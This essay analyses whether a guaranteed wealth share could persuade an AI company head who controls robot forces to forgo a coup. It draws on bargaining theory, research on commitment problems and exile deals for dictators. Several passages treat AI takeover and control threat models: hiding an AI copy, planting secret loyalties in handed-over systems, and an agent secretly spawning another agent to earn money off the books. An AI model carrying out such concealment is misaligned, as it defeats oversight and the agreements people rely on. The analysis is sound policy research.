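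Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people on six continents how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. People chose a prize in a hypothetical lottery, from $10,000 to $100 billion in tenfold steps, knowing that the odds were the same for every prize (ZME Science, *How much money do you need for an ideal life?*). In every country, only a minority, between 8% and 39%, chose the largest prize, which would have made them the richest person in the world. In 86% of the countries, most people thought they could have their ideal life with $10 million or less, according to the University of Exeter.

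This test is demanding because the larger prizes cost nothing extra. Even the satiable ruler in the formula would choose $100 billion, since more is always at least slightly better for him. People who turned it down seem to have a limit to how much they want. The minority who took it do not necessarily have linear preferences, since someone can choose the biggest free prize without being willing to risk their life for it. However, the money was imaginary, and some people may have thought it greedy to ask for more. They were also picturing what money can buy today, which excludes things like an extra thousand years of life.

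The larger difficulty is that future power-holders won't be a random sample. The Optimist Daily (2022) reports that the people with unlimited wants in this study tended to be young city-dwellers who prized power, success and independence, a description that roughly fits technology founders. Forethought adds that people whose wants level off may end up controlling few resources, because they are less willing to take risky gambles with high rewards. Founders who have repeatedly staked their fortunes on new ventures have shown some willingness to take such gambles.

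How billionaires use their money might show whether great wealth would satisfy a selfish ruler. Forethought estimates that they give away only about 6% of their potential income, which seems to be weak evidence that it would not. The estimate is rough. It takes the $190 billion that people with more than $30 million gave in 2022 and assumes that billionaires gave a quarter of it, because they hold about a quarter of that group's wealth.

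Forethought says that billionaires probably reinvest most of their income, and that giving may make up 20% to 50% of what they spend. If so, they consume between $50 billion and $200 billion a year, out of a potential $800 billion. They seem to want far less for themselves than they could buy, which is encouraging for the bargain.

Some of the ultra-wealthy may keep the rest simply because they are slow to part with it. Bradach argues in *Slow Philanthropy* that their giving often lags behind their ambitions. Others may want to provide for their heirs, or may value the control that comes with owning a large company. A guaranteed share could easily provide for heirs, but it could not replace that control.

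### Wants that grow with wealth

Moorhouse and MacAskill pose a more direct challenge with their examples of selfish wants that need not level off, such as endless copies of oneself or a collection of galaxies.

A model in Forethought's essay on moral public goods shows how linear preferences could come to dominate a selfish person's choices. Each person values "basics" such as food, shelter and luxuries with rapidly diminishing returns, and values simulations of himself linearly. With Forethought's illustrative numbers, a dictator with $100 trillion spends $400 on basics and the rest on copies of himself. The first $400 is worth twice as much to him as any later $400, but he spends about 250 billion times as much on copies, so they provide almost all the value of being a dictator. He would therefore bargain like someone with linear preferences and demand a share of about 56%.

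Real people's wants may be less lopsided. Let w be the fraction of the value a ruler places on total control that comes from wants that never level off. A small share can satisfy his other wants but does little for these, so it is worth at most about 1 − w. With p at 50% and q at 90%, he accepts a tiny share as long as w is below about 44%. Above that, the share he requires rises sharply, from 12.5 billionths at a w of 40% to 11% of everything at a w of 50%. A power-holder can therefore have some boundless ambitions and still accept a tiny share, provided that they aren't the main reason he wants power.

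Growth tends to push w up, because the ruler's ordinary wants are soon as satisfied as they can be, while the number of copies he could make keeps rising. Abundance was supposed to make him easy to buy off, but it could leave no one able to offer him a large enough share.

There is reason to doubt that many people would go this far, because someone can always want more without having linear preferences. A collector with linear preferences would rather take a 50% chance of owning every galaxy than a 90% chance of owning half of them, even if losing left him with nothing. Most stamp collectors would not risk their albums on a similar bet. A collection's value to its owner could keep rising as it grows, but so slowly that he would rather keep what he has than gamble it for more. It is unknown whether people with much longer lives and altered minds would feel the same way.

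### Wanting to rule

The discussion so far has assumed that the power-holder wants things resources can buy, but some people want to rule. Forethought describes people as having "a bunch of things they like, including their own power", and wanting more of those things directly. For such a person, wealth is at best a partial substitute for command, because owning any number of galaxies wouldn't oblige anyone on Earth to obey him.

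Let r be the fraction of the value of total control that comes from commanding other people or outranking them. A guaranteed share can supply only the remaining 1 − r, so he accepts if

q · (1 − r) · u(s) ≥ p

With p still at 50% and q at 90%, he accepts a share of about 3.8 billionths if r is 30%, and the bargain works almost as well as before. If r is 50%, the offer is worth at most 0.45 to him, which is less than the coup is worth, and no amount of money changes that. This ruler may therefore refuse any share, whereas the man who wants copies of himself would accept a large enough one.

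Abundance could make the problem worse. Today a rich man can buy obedience because other people need wages. If everyone receives Plan A's dividend of $1.6 million a year, few people will take orders from him for money. He could have obedient robots instead, but they may not satisfy someone who enjoys power over people.

Part of what he wants may still be divisible. He could go on running his company, hold an office with limited powers, or govern a community whose members chose to live there and could leave. Plan A makes a similar concession by letting China's leader keep his job. Every such concession lowers r, but it also leaves him with influence he could use to escape the deal. Rank can't be divided, because only one of two rivals can come first.

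A commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that "pure conquerors", unlike fanatics, would in principle be open to trade and compromise. That seems plausible, since a conqueror has no doctrine that forbids him from making deals. But this willingness helps only if the other side can offer something he wants as much as conquest.

A ruler may have selfish desires that are worse than the wish to command. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* notes that malevolent people, such as sadists, may enjoy making others suffer for its own sake. This desire might even be satiable, but satisfying it would mean giving the ruler victims. No decent government could offer that, so in the bargain the desire counts towards r.

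A ruler may cling to office because he loves ruling or because he fears what will happen to him if he stops. If he fears that his successors might hang him, his problem is a low q, and better protection could solve it. The two motives can look identical from outside, so the government could spend years improving its guarantees for someone who would never have accepted them. Nobody has measured r for the heads of AI companies or for generals. Their own statements would be poor evidence, because someone who wanted to rule the world would have reason to hide it.

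### When to make the offer

The formula also implies that contenders are much easier to satisfy while they still fear one another. Suppose ten of them are equally well placed and at most one can win, so that none has more than a 10% chance. Each satiable contender would then accept a quarter of a billionth, even if he had only 50% confidence in the promise. Once one of them has pulled ahead and believes he has a 95% chance of winning, no share, however large, would persuade him to accept a promise he trusts that little. For satiable people, the main advantage of acting early is that a much less believable promise is enough, since the saving in money hardly matters.

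Contenders with linear preferences remain hard to satisfy even then. If q is 90%, each of the ten demands 11%, for a total of 111% of everything. An early deal can satisfy all of them only if the promise is extremely reliable, or if they expect a struggle to end quite often with nobody winning.

Accepting early also doesn't stop a contender from changing his mind later. One who takes the offer when his chance of winning is 10% will want to reconsider if it reaches 95%. The agreement therefore has to keep his chance low by making him share command of the AI systems and admit inspectors from the start, or he could benefit from the deal while waiting for better odds.

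Another reason to hurry is that people may become very rich before they bargain. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss dividing the future by Nash bargaining, a standard model in which the parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over having no deal. Forethought suggests that if the bargaining happened now, people with both ordinary and linear wants might get most of what they want just from goods that satisfy them quickly. Once they were very rich, they would already have those goods, and only the linear wants would be left to bargain over.

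For example, the man who spends $400 on basics finds an offer of $400 attractive while he has nothing. Once he has it, he spends every further dollar on copies of himself, so he bargains as if his wants had always been linear. This assumes that his $400 is safe whatever he does. If he would lose his existing fortune in a failed coup, his comforts are still at stake, and that risk should make him more cautious.

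The leaders of today's AI companies are already rich enough to buy almost any comfort for sale, so the time when a small offer would have been enough may have passed. But money cannot yet buy several more centuries of healthy life, or safety from a war fought with superhuman weapons. An offer that included these would still appeal to ordinary wants.

A ruler may also accept a smaller share if he doesn't yet know what he will want. In another footnote, Forethought points out that nobody yet knows what they would want after long reflection, so people might accept a fair procedure now that they would reject once they knew their own conclusions. If the chief executive sees a 20% chance that he will one day want to collect galaxies, and would otherwise be satiable, he would accept a share of about 2.3 billionths today. If he waits and discovers that he is a collector, he will require 56%.

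An early offer has to go to more people, because nobody can tell yet which of them will hold power. If their wants are satiable, this is not much of an obstacle, because giving a thousand people a millionth of all resources each would take 0.1% of the total.

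## Why the promise is hard to believe

So far, the chief executive has had to guess q, the chance that the government keeps its word. He has reason to guess low, even if everyone he negotiates with is honest.

While the chief executive commands the robots, the government has a strong reason to pay him, because he could attack if it didn't. Once he hands them over, the danger is gone and the government gains nothing from the payments, but it still has to find the money every year. Voters ask why a man who threatened them is the richest person alive, and a presidential candidate who never signed the deal could win an election by promising to stop paying. The chief executive can foresee all this, so he keeps the robots, even though he and the government would both have preferred the deal to a fight.

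Economists and political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) describes it in the scientific background to that year's Nobel prize in economics, awarded to Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson for research on how institutions form and affect prosperity. People can offer to compensate an elite for agreeing peacefully to reform, but they have no incentive to pay once the elite has given up power. A credible guarantee has to create that incentive.

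### Bargains with nobody to enforce them

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight. War destroys lives and wealth, so some peaceful division should leave both sides better off than fighting would. States may miss it because each knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't. Even if they understand each other perfectly, they may fail to settle on a division if nobody can make them keep an agreement.

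Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace, even if they meet every day for years. People often cooperate because the other side would stop cooperating if they cheated, but a dead gunslinger can't retaliate, and neither can a disarmed ruler whose fortune the government has just confiscated.

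The same reasoning explains why a side that expects to grow weaker may attack. On Fearon's account, it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid a war, but once stronger, it would have been tempted to push harder, and Austria would have had to accept it. Fearon thinks proposing such a deal would have been pointless, though he doubts that fear of a stronger Russia alone caused the war.

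The chief executive would be choosing to become weaker. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large a loss of power makes fighting the better option. Suppose fighting destroys a fraction d of everything at stake, and waiting lowers a side's chance of winning by Δ. If both sides care enough about the future, the weakening side should fight now whenever

Δ · (1 − d) > d

The left side is what it gains by fighting now instead of later, and the right side is what the fighting destroys. If a coup would destroy a tenth of the economy, an expected fall of just over 11 percentage points in the chance of winning is enough to provoke one. Handing over the robots might cut the chief executive's chance of winning from 50% to zero, in which case he should fight unless the coup would destroy at least a third of the economy.

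Those figures assume that he has linear preferences. Powell's model is more encouraging for a satiable ruler. It implies that the most a government can credibly leave to a disarmed opponent is what it would lose by fighting him for it. That will not satisfy someone who wants half of everything, but the satiable ruler wants only about a billionth, so the cost of confiscating his share may partly protect him. For example, if confiscation would cost the government two billionths of the economy in lawsuits, unrest and frightened investors, it would do better to leave him alone.

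But that protection is weak. Once someone has given up power, a government may need only a signature to take his money. Governments also confiscate property for reasons other than profit, such as punishing the owner, pleasing voters or stopping him from seeking power again.

Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and transitions to democracy. *The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory test of the theory that people will agree on efficient policies whoever holds power, if nothing obstructs their bargaining. Players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if using them meant redistributing political power. The experiment gives the mechanism some support, but the players didn't risk prison or death, so it doesn't show how strong the mechanism would be in a real struggle for a state.

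### Why elites fear being replaced

*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) uses a similar idea to explain why rulers sometimes keep their countries poor. New technology and better institutions would enlarge the economy, and the ruler could in principle take part of the gain. But change often erodes his advantages as the incumbent, making him more likely to lose power. If he could trust his successor to pay him a share of the growth, he would have less reason to resist the change.

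In their model, elites rarely block development when they are deeply entrenched or face a lot of political competition. Entrenched elites expect to survive the change, while those with many rivals may lose power sooner by holding the country back. The elites that block development have few competitors but see their power under threat, and they are more likely to block it when more depends on holding power.

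The head of a leading AI company could easily be in that position. He has few rivals, the government has begun to threaten him, and advanced AI makes the stakes enormous. In Forethought's coup scenario, the chief executive builds his drones after the government tries to break up his company. Pairing an offer with a slow, uncertain threat could therefore provoke the coup the offer was meant to prevent.

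*Will Competition over Advanced AI Lead to War?* applies Fearon's argument to states and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligence. A state about to develop it can promise to share the benefits, but its rivals know that it will soon be able to ignore them.

### The ruler's own promise

The government also doubts the chief executive's promise not to try again, because the deal makes him very rich and he could spend the money on a second attempt. Yemen's former president Ali Abdullah Saleh accepted immunity and later helped rebels take the country's capital.

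The danger is greatest when the payment makes its recipient stronger. Powell gives the examples of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in the 1967 war. Whoever gave up such territory would be weaker in the next round of bargaining and might have to concede more. Energy, computing power and robot factories could have the same effect. According to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, a country or company that claimed the unowned resources of the solar system could turn a temporary lead into permanent superiority. It might command a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun, and could outgrow everyone else without fighting. A power-holder whose guaranteed share let him settle space early might eventually become stronger than the government that paid him.

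He could also cheat from the start by surrendering his robots but hiding a copy of the AI or leaving secret loyalties in the systems he hands over. A government that cannot rule this out will be tempted to imprison him as a precaution. Because he can foresee that too, he has a reason to keep a hidden copy.

Keeping the share small therefore helps, and a satiable ruler would lose almost nothing by it. In the $6 quadrillion economy, a millionth of output is $6 billion a year, which buys every ordinary luxury, while a thousandth is $6 trillion a year and could pay for an army. Paying him in houses, medical care and an income would be safer than giving him data centres, but he would then have no power to defend his wealth.

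### Paying early and in several places

If the government paid him before he disarmed, he would no longer have to worry about getting the money, but he could take it and keep the robots. Exchanging payments for robots in stages would reduce the risk to both sides.

A later result of Fearon's, which Powell retells, suggests why stages might help. Two states bargain over land that also brings military strength. They avoid war as long as each concession changes the balance of power only slightly. The weaker state gives way gradually, always on terms as good as it could expect from fighting. War can break out if a single concession, such as a mountain pass, shifts the balance suddenly. In Powell's version, the shift has to be fairly large to cause war, again about 11 percentage points if fighting destroys a tenth of the benefits.

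Robots can change hands a thousand at a time, but command of the AI systems may be impossible to transfer gradually, because whoever holds the right credentials could control every copy at once. Even a carefully staged exchange might therefore have one step that neither side dares to take first.

Early payment is also difficult because most of the promised wealth doesn't exist yet. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that an escrow agent, who holds property until both sides have done their part, cannot hold wealth that nobody has. In most common-law countries, people generally cannot sign over income they expect from a contract nobody has made yet. If governments later auction the resources of space, money set aside now could buy a proportionate part. If they instead give every citizen an equal claim, today's money may be a trivial fraction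 of the total.

A later government can try to take back whatever a power-holder receives early. It can easily confiscate a bank balance, but a medical treatment that has already worked is harder to take back. A longer life may therefore be a more secure reward than a larger fortune, although he still needs somebody to keep him safe.

Dividing a ruler's assets among several holders would protect him if any one of them broke its promise. Suppose five countries each hold a fund large enough to satisfy him, and each has an 80% chance of honouring the agreement. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one pays is 99.97%. A satiable ruler who would reject a single government's promise could reasonably accept this arrangement. A ruler with linear preferences gains nothing from it, because on average he still loses a fifth of his money.

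The calculation depends on the five countries being independent. A state with far better AI could pressure all of them at once, or they could all come to believe that he deserves nothing. He can also live in only one country at a time, so dividing his money among five does less to protect him personally.

### Outside guarantors and private weapons

Fearon's gunslingers need a sheriff to enforce their deal, and other states could try to play that role. Ukraine gave up the nuclear arsenal it had inherited from the Soviet Union in return for security assurances from Russia and other countries, and Russia later violated them. *Law-Following AI 3*, an essay about how AI could make agreements more credible, cites this case and says that observers might reasonably doubt any such disarmament deal.

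A guarantor's promise is also hard to believe, because protecting a former ruler is a burden once he is no longer dangerous. Nigeria, for example, sheltered Liberia's Charles Taylor and then gave him up. A guarantor that expects to arrange more deals has some reason to protect its reputation. But as Forethought argues in its essay on early agreements, neither reputation nor sanctions will restrain a state that can win a decisive advantage by breaking its word. Within a few years of signing, a guarantor could also become too weak to protect anyone because of rapid AI progress.

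Ordinary courts may give the power-holder even less protection. They can release people from contracts made under duress, and if he had a drone army when the government made its promise, later governments would have an obvious case for claiming duress.

A power-holder might prefer to keep some means of self-defence, as Augusto Pinochet did when he stayed in command of Chile's army after leaving the presidency. In Powell's terms, others would then lose more by taking his share. His force would have to be large enough to make those losses serious but too small to seize the state.

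Forethought considers a similar balance between the United States and China, in which both countries grow in proportion to each other and retaliate against small violations. This works only if each can see what the other has, no single violation can be decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences so that each side stayed vulnerable and had less to gain from cheating.

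Weapons that give an advantage to whoever strikes first would upset this balance. Fearon shows that if striking first improves a side's chances by more than the combined costs of war, no peaceful division is stable, because at least one side would always do better by attacking. Tiny drones that can kill a country's leaders in an afternoon may well be such weapons, and either side could build them in secret.

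Limiting the government's strength would probably be safer than preserving the chief executive's. Fearon observes that a rising state may have an incentive to give away some of its new power, since this makes others less inclined to attack it. If the army, regional governments and several independent agencies each controlled some of the chief executive's robots, no single official could seize the executive's share by force. Dividing power is the purpose of the bargain anyway, so the public would give up little by offering this guarantee. It would fail if all those bodies agreed to stop paying him, but that would be harder to arrange than a decision by one president.

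### Contracts that AI systems enforce

In their Forethought essay on compromise, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that superintelligence "could enable iron-clad contracts", so that a lack of trust would no longer prevent deals. If they are right, q could be close to 100% and most of the difficulties above would disappear.

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes how AGI might enforce a constitution. People write the constitution and train an AGI to understand it and to have the goal of enforcing it. They then either let that AGI run the country or build all police and military AI systems to obey the constitution and consult the AGI when its meaning is unclear. They store copies of the AGI in several places so that it is hard to destroy. Because the enforcing systems will learn and change over time, people can reload the original AGI to check that newer versions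 still have the same goals. The essay compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way, if each could verify that all of the other's police and military AI systems obeyed it. A deal with the chief executive could be a clause in a constitution that these systems obey. They would refuse to help him stage a coup, but they would also refuse a later president's order to confiscate his share, so he would no longer depend on others continuing to want to pay him.

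The obvious objection is that whoever controls the AI systems enforcing the contract can decide whether it is honored. Somebody has to train the systems, run the computers and install the updates. If the government does this, it can retrain them to stop the payments. If the power-holder's company does it, he can make them secretly loyal to him and will have given up nothing. Inspectors would need to read an AI system's goals reliably from its internal workings, and MacAskill's argument relies on future advances to make this possible. They would also have to find every system, because one hidden army could be enough to overturn the agreement.

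Forethought's 2026 essay on early agreements discusses several ways around this. Each side could authorize an AI system to retaliate against violations, even when retaliating would no longer benefit that side. Each side could also install a system that damages its own side if that side breaks the deal. But either device is reassuring only if the other side can check that it works as claimed, which may be as hard as checking for secret weapons.

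Alternatively, both sides could build an independent enforcer together. A force strong enough to uphold the deal would be an enormous prize for anyone who captured it, which helps explain why a world police force has never been feasible. Forethought thinks an AI enforcer could avoid this problem, since the two sides might design it so that its motives are easy to verify and impossible to tamper with. Its essay also mentions a 2025 proposal by Goldstein and Salib for rival powers to develop frontier AI together. Forethought is more hopeful than not that such deals can be enforced, but warns that leaders may find the most promising methods too strange and untested to trust.

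A joint enforcer would have to be ready before the chief executive disarms, while each side can still withdraw if the other tampers with the design. The robots could then pass directly from him to the enforcer, so that the government never has unrestrained command of them. This would largely solve the problem of who goes first. But everyone would have to get the enforcer right before relying on it, because making it impossible to corrupt may also make its mistakes impossible to correct.

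An agreement could include an expiry date to limit the damage from mistakes. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew how valuable the continent's resources would be. But a ruler who has disarmed would be in a very weak position at the first review, so he would have good reason to insist on permanent terms.

*Law-Following AI 3* considers a less ambitious deal, in which two AI companies agree to split their future profits. An AI agent working for one company could create a second agent that secretly earns money and sends cheques directly to the shareholders. The money would never appear in the company's accounts, so the other company would struggle to claim its share. A government that owed the chief executive a fraction of national output could likewise keep some production out of the official accounts.

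To prevent this, the companies would use only advanced AI agents that obey the law and treat the agreement as binding. A neutral inspector would check the agents without passing on trade secrets. If the companies went to court, neither could use AI unless the other had equal access to it, and any unclear term would mean tighter limits on the agents. *Law-Following AI 3* concedes that this arrangement would probably not be watertight. It is particularly weak for a former power-holder, because a legislature could change the law to allow confiscation, and an AI system that obeys the law would presumably carry it out.

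Assadi suggests that advanced lie detection might also help people coordinate. It could reveal whether the chief executive has hidden a copy of his AI. But it would do less to reassure him that the promise will be kept, because a sincere president may still have a successor who wants the money back.

### Whether property rights would survive

A guaranteed share is a kind of property, and people disagree about whether today's property rights would survive superintelligence. Sceptics argue that ownership is an entry in a government database, and that it lasts only while somebody is willing and able to defend it by force. The Aztecs' gold did not protect them from a stronger Spanish army. A chief executive whose AI obeyed only him would be very unlikely to resign just because his board had the legal right to dismiss him.

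A superintelligence that answered to nobody would have even less reason to respect human property. Even if it obeyed the letter of the law, it could persuade people to sign away their possessions. Some sceptics add that a benevolent AI might not preserve existing fortunes either, since it would have no moral reason to favour whoever happened to be rich when it arrived.

People who think property rights could survive reply that companies already train their models to follow written rules, including rules against breaking the law. To make an AI serve him alone, a chief executive would have to change those rules publicly or corrupt the people who train and test it. If nobody managed this, the new economy would grow out of the old one, and the people who owned much of the old one would have the influence and the motive to keep money valuable. Even a small group that shared control of superintelligence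 might divide the gains according to existing shareholdings because it would be convenient.

The sceptics answer that conspirators would more naturally divide everything equally among themselves, and that a chief executive could fill important posts with loyalists and take control through steps that each looked harmless. They seem right about what could happen once one person or AI system is far stronger than everyone else. The defenders' account is more plausible while companies, courts and armies still limit one another, which is also the situation the bargain tries to preserve.

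Doubts about whether property will keep its value can make a coup more tempting, even if those doubts are wrong. A founder who expects shares and bank accounts to become worthless won't rely on the fortune he already has, let alone a promise of more, and may conclude that only control will keep him safe.

But some of these risks should not affect his choice between a coup and a deal. If AI escaped everyone's control, a state he had seized would be as useless to him as a promised fortune, so this risk reduces the value of both options in the same proportion. The risk that someone else will seize power after he disarms should affect his choice, because it reduces only the value of the deal.

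Suppose he puts that risk at 30% and would otherwise be 90% confident in the promise. His q then falls to 63%. If his own coup still has a 50% chance of success, the smallest share he would accept rises from 1.25 to 3.8 billionths if he is satiable, and from 56% to 79% of everything if his preferences are linear. At a risk of 45%, no share is large enough. He therefore has good reason to insist that his rivals disarm when he does.

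## Exile deals for dictators

A dictator who steps down faces the same commitment problem as a chief executive who hands over his robots. An exile deal is meant to solve this problem. The dictator gives up office and moves to another country that agrees to take him in, where his successors cannot easily reach him.

A foreign government often provides the dictator's safe passage, which may simply mean a plane. The host country lets him stay and agrees, openly or tacitly, not to hand him over to his successors or to a court. He also needs money, although many dictators have already stolen enough.

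His opponents agree because they get the capital city without fighting for it, and the governments that broker the deal avoid a massacre or a military intervention. The host has the least to gain. It may want to help an old ally or please a stronger country, but Daniel Krcmaric (2014) points out in *The Price of Justice* that a former ruler is of little use to the state that shelters him. Even mild foreign pressure may therefore persuade the host to give him up.

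The acceptance condition needs only a small change to fit this case. Let staying in power be worth 1 to the ruler, death or prison 0, and a secure exile e. He leaves if

q · e ≥ p

where p is his chance of surviving in power if he fights on, and q is the chance that the host keeps its word. Suppose exile is worth half as much to him as office. With a 5% chance of surviving, he should leave even if he thinks the host only 10% likely to protect him. With a 40% chance he needs to be 80% sure of the host, and above 50% he should refuse even a perfectly reliable one.

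### The terms that rulers obtained

Idi Amin, who had presided over the killing of some 300,000 people, left Uganda in 1979 as rebels and the Tanzanian army closed in on his capital. According to Krcmaric's 2020 book on exile, *The Justice Dilemma*, Amin stayed briefly in Libya and then settled in a villa in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, where he swam at the Hilton in the mornings and had massages at the Intercontinental. In 1986, after a rigged election and mass protests, Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines called the White House, and an American air force plane took him to Hawaii. The same year, French and American diplomats persuaded Haiti's Jean-Claude Duvalier to retire to the French Riviera.

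The terms for another Haitian ruler, General Raoul Cédras, are much better documented. He helped overthrow the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in 1991. *U.S. Gives Cedras a Lucrative Deal to Get Out of Haiti* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) reported that the United States had earlier that year offered him a multimillion-dollar package to leave, and that the deal fell through because he was sure the Americans were bluffing. The regime signed an agreement on 18 September 1994, after learning that an American intervention had begun. According to the Congressional Research Service report *Haiti*, the agreement provided for American troops to enter unopposed, the military leaders to resign, and the legislature to grant the military an amnesty.

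The Americans wanted Cédras out before Aristide came home on 15 October, but he still delayed his departure until they agreed to rent three houses for a year: his own, his mother-in-law's and one on the beach. They also flew him to Panama on a chartered Boeing 757, paid a year's living expenses for a party of six there, and admitted 23 of his relatives and associates to the United States. People close to the arrangements told the Los Angeles Times that the total cost would run into the millions.

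The Clinton administration denied that this was a bribe. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State* (1994), Sandy Berger, the deputy national security adviser, said that the rent for all three houses was $5,000 a month, that the government would sublet them, and that nobody had given Cédras immunity from criminal charges. A banking source thought Cédras already had tens of millions of dollars, so $60,000 in rent can't have persuaded him to leave. He had refused millions while he thought he could stay, and he left once American soldiers were in the streets.

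Cedras left Haiti without much protection. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ex-Leader Cedras and Family Exiled to Panama* (1994), Haiti's amnesty law covered political crimes but did not rule out prosecution for human rights violations. Panama guarded the family for two weeks. A month after his arrival, Deseret News' *Cedras Holed Up in Panama High Rise* (1994) reported that he was living in a 17-storey apartment building, where two unarmed watchmen in the lobby spent most of their time keeping out journalists. A leader with better prospects at home would probably have wanted stronger protection.

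Yahya Jammeh had ruled The Gambia for 22 years when he lost an election on 1 December 2016 and refused to step down. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) threatened to remove him by force. He flew into exile in Equatorial Guinea on 21 January 2017, with ECOWAS troops ready to act.

Jammeh's terms looked generous. Under the *Joint Declaration* that ECOWAS, the African Union and the United Nations issued that day, he would leave only "temporarily" and could return whenever he chose, with his rights as a citizen and party leader intact. The three organisations promised to work for the safety of his family, ministers and supporters, and to prevent the seizure of property "lawfully belonging" to him. They would also try to prevent harassment of, or sanctions against, any country that took him in. In return, he let Adama Barrow, who had won the election, take power. ECOWAS halted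 its military operation.

The protection for host countries was a sensible addition, since exile deals usually fail because of foreign pressure on the host. But most of the other promises depended on Barrow's government, which was not one of the three organisations making them. The organisations committed only to "work with" it on Jammeh's safety, property and return. The word "lawfully" also left room to take whatever he had stolen.

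Jammeh had asked for more. Senegal's foreign minister told Reuters that Jammeh's team had drafted a declaration giving him every guarantee, but that regional leaders did not agree to immunity (THISDAY, 2017). The Point, a Gambian newspaper, reports that nobody signed a concrete agreement for his return. If he felt safe, it was probably because he was going to Equatorial Guinea, a dictatorship that has not joined the International Criminal Court (ICC), the permanent court for war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity.

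### Where they go, and whether they stay away

Jammeh's choice fits a wider pattern. *Where Do Ousted Dictators Go?* (Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch, 2017) lists the destinations of all dictators who had gone into exile since 1946. They went to 52 countries. The United States, the United Kingdom, Russia, Argentina and France took in the most, with at least five each. Dictators from the developing world overwhelmingly went to the country that had once colonised theirs.

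Three of those five leading hosts are long-standing democracies, yet fleeing dictators generally avoid democracies. Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch find an exception for democracies that are major powers allied with the ruler. In other democracies, he has reason to fear independent courts and voters who dislike having him as a neighbour. A ruler choosing a host is in effect looking for a high q, which an unaccountable government may be better able to provide.

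Exile is also risky for the successors, because the former leader may try to return to power. Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch (2023), in *I'll Be Back?*, link exiled leaders to instability in the countries they left, including civil conflicts, coups and protests. Unstable countries are more likely to produce exiles in the first place, but the link also held when Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch compared cases where a leader escaped abroad with cases where he was killed.

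In *Life after exile*, Hidaka, Kubota and Yukawa (2025) tracked what happened to exiled leaders and found that most eventually returned home and resumed power. Not every exiled leader is a disgraced dictator like Amin. Aristide, for example, spent three years in exile before American troops brought him back.

Exile far from home may pose less danger to a new government than exile nearby. Good Authority's *Is exile a dead end* (2026) describes a study of revolutions between 1900 and 2014, 31% of which involved at least one challenger who had been in exile. Those revolutions tended to be longer and more violent, especially when the exiles had stayed in a neighbouring country or the same region. Most of these exiles were opponents of a government and few had ever run one, so the finding applies to deposed rulers only by analogy. But it suggests that Marcos's successors were safer with him in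 Hawaii than somewhere closer, from which he could have returned with an army.

### What changed after 1998

Exile deals have become rarer, and Krcmaric thinks international justice is the main reason. Amin could retire to Jeddah because nobody expected a foreign government or court to prosecute him. Since the late 1990s, several former rulers have been brought before international courts. A ruler responsible for many deaths now has to worry that he could go into exile and still end up in prison.

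To test this, Krcmaric recorded whether each leader went into exile in each year he held power. His 2014 conference draft covers 5,257 of these leader-years from 1960 to 1997 and 2,224 from 1998 to 2010. A leader counts as *culpable* from the year his government begins a campaign that deliberately kills at least 1,000 noncombatants, and stays culpable for as long as he rules. For example, Guinea's Ahmed Sékou Touré, who ruled from 1958 to 1984, counts as culpable from 1960. The comparison controls for the intensity of any civil war, attempts to overthrow the leader, whether the country was a democracy, and how closely it voted with the West at the United Nations.

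Krcmaric divides the data at 1998 because Britain arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, that year. No foreign state had previously arrested a former leader for international crimes. Before then, culpable leaders went into exile at almost the same rate as others. Afterwards, they were about seven times less likely to go into exile according to the draft, and about six times according to Krcmaric's *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, which summarises his published article. The rate for other leaders barely changed. This contrast is the best part of the evidence, because a general decline in the appeal of exile should have affected both groups.

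If culpable leaders can't leave safely, we would expect them to fight longer. Krcmaric tested this on pairs of governments and rebel groups at war, 268 from before 1998 and 94 from after. He found no clear relationship between a leader's crimes and the length of a war in the earlier period. After 1998, according to his book, having a culpable leader in power halved the likelihood of a war ending.

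The same threat may also deter atrocities, since a ruler who wants to keep exile available has a reason not to start killing civilians. In Krcmaric's 2015 dissertation, also called *The Justice Dilemma*, leaders were about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities after 1998 than before. In the book, the figure is over six. Krcmaric's dilemma is that any promise of safety generous enough to end a war may make the next ruler less afraid to start killing.

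### How far to trust these results

The estimate that culpable leaders after 1998 were about six times less likely to go into exile than others is very uncertain. Few leaders go into exile in any given year, and culpable leaders are a minority, so a handful of cases can change the estimate substantially. The margin of error in the 2014 draft suggests that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to more than 40 times.

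The result on civil wars is weaker. In the draft, wars under culpable leaders also tended to last longer before 1998, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The difference after 1998 is larger and probably not due to chance. But the increase between the two periods is only about 1.3 times its standard error, the usual measure of how much an estimate varies by chance, and researchers normally look for about two times. The draft gives decent evidence that recent wars last longer under culpable leaders, but not that the events of 1998 are the reason.

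The end of the Cold War is an obvious rival explanation, because it gave the superpowers less reason to shelter their former clients. Krcmaric therefore looked at 1989 to 1997 alone, and still found no gap in exile rates between culpable and other leaders. This weakens the rival explanation, though nine years is a short period for studying something so rare. He also ran a computer search for the year in which the exile rate of culpable leaders changed most sharply, without specifying a year in advance, and the result was 1997.

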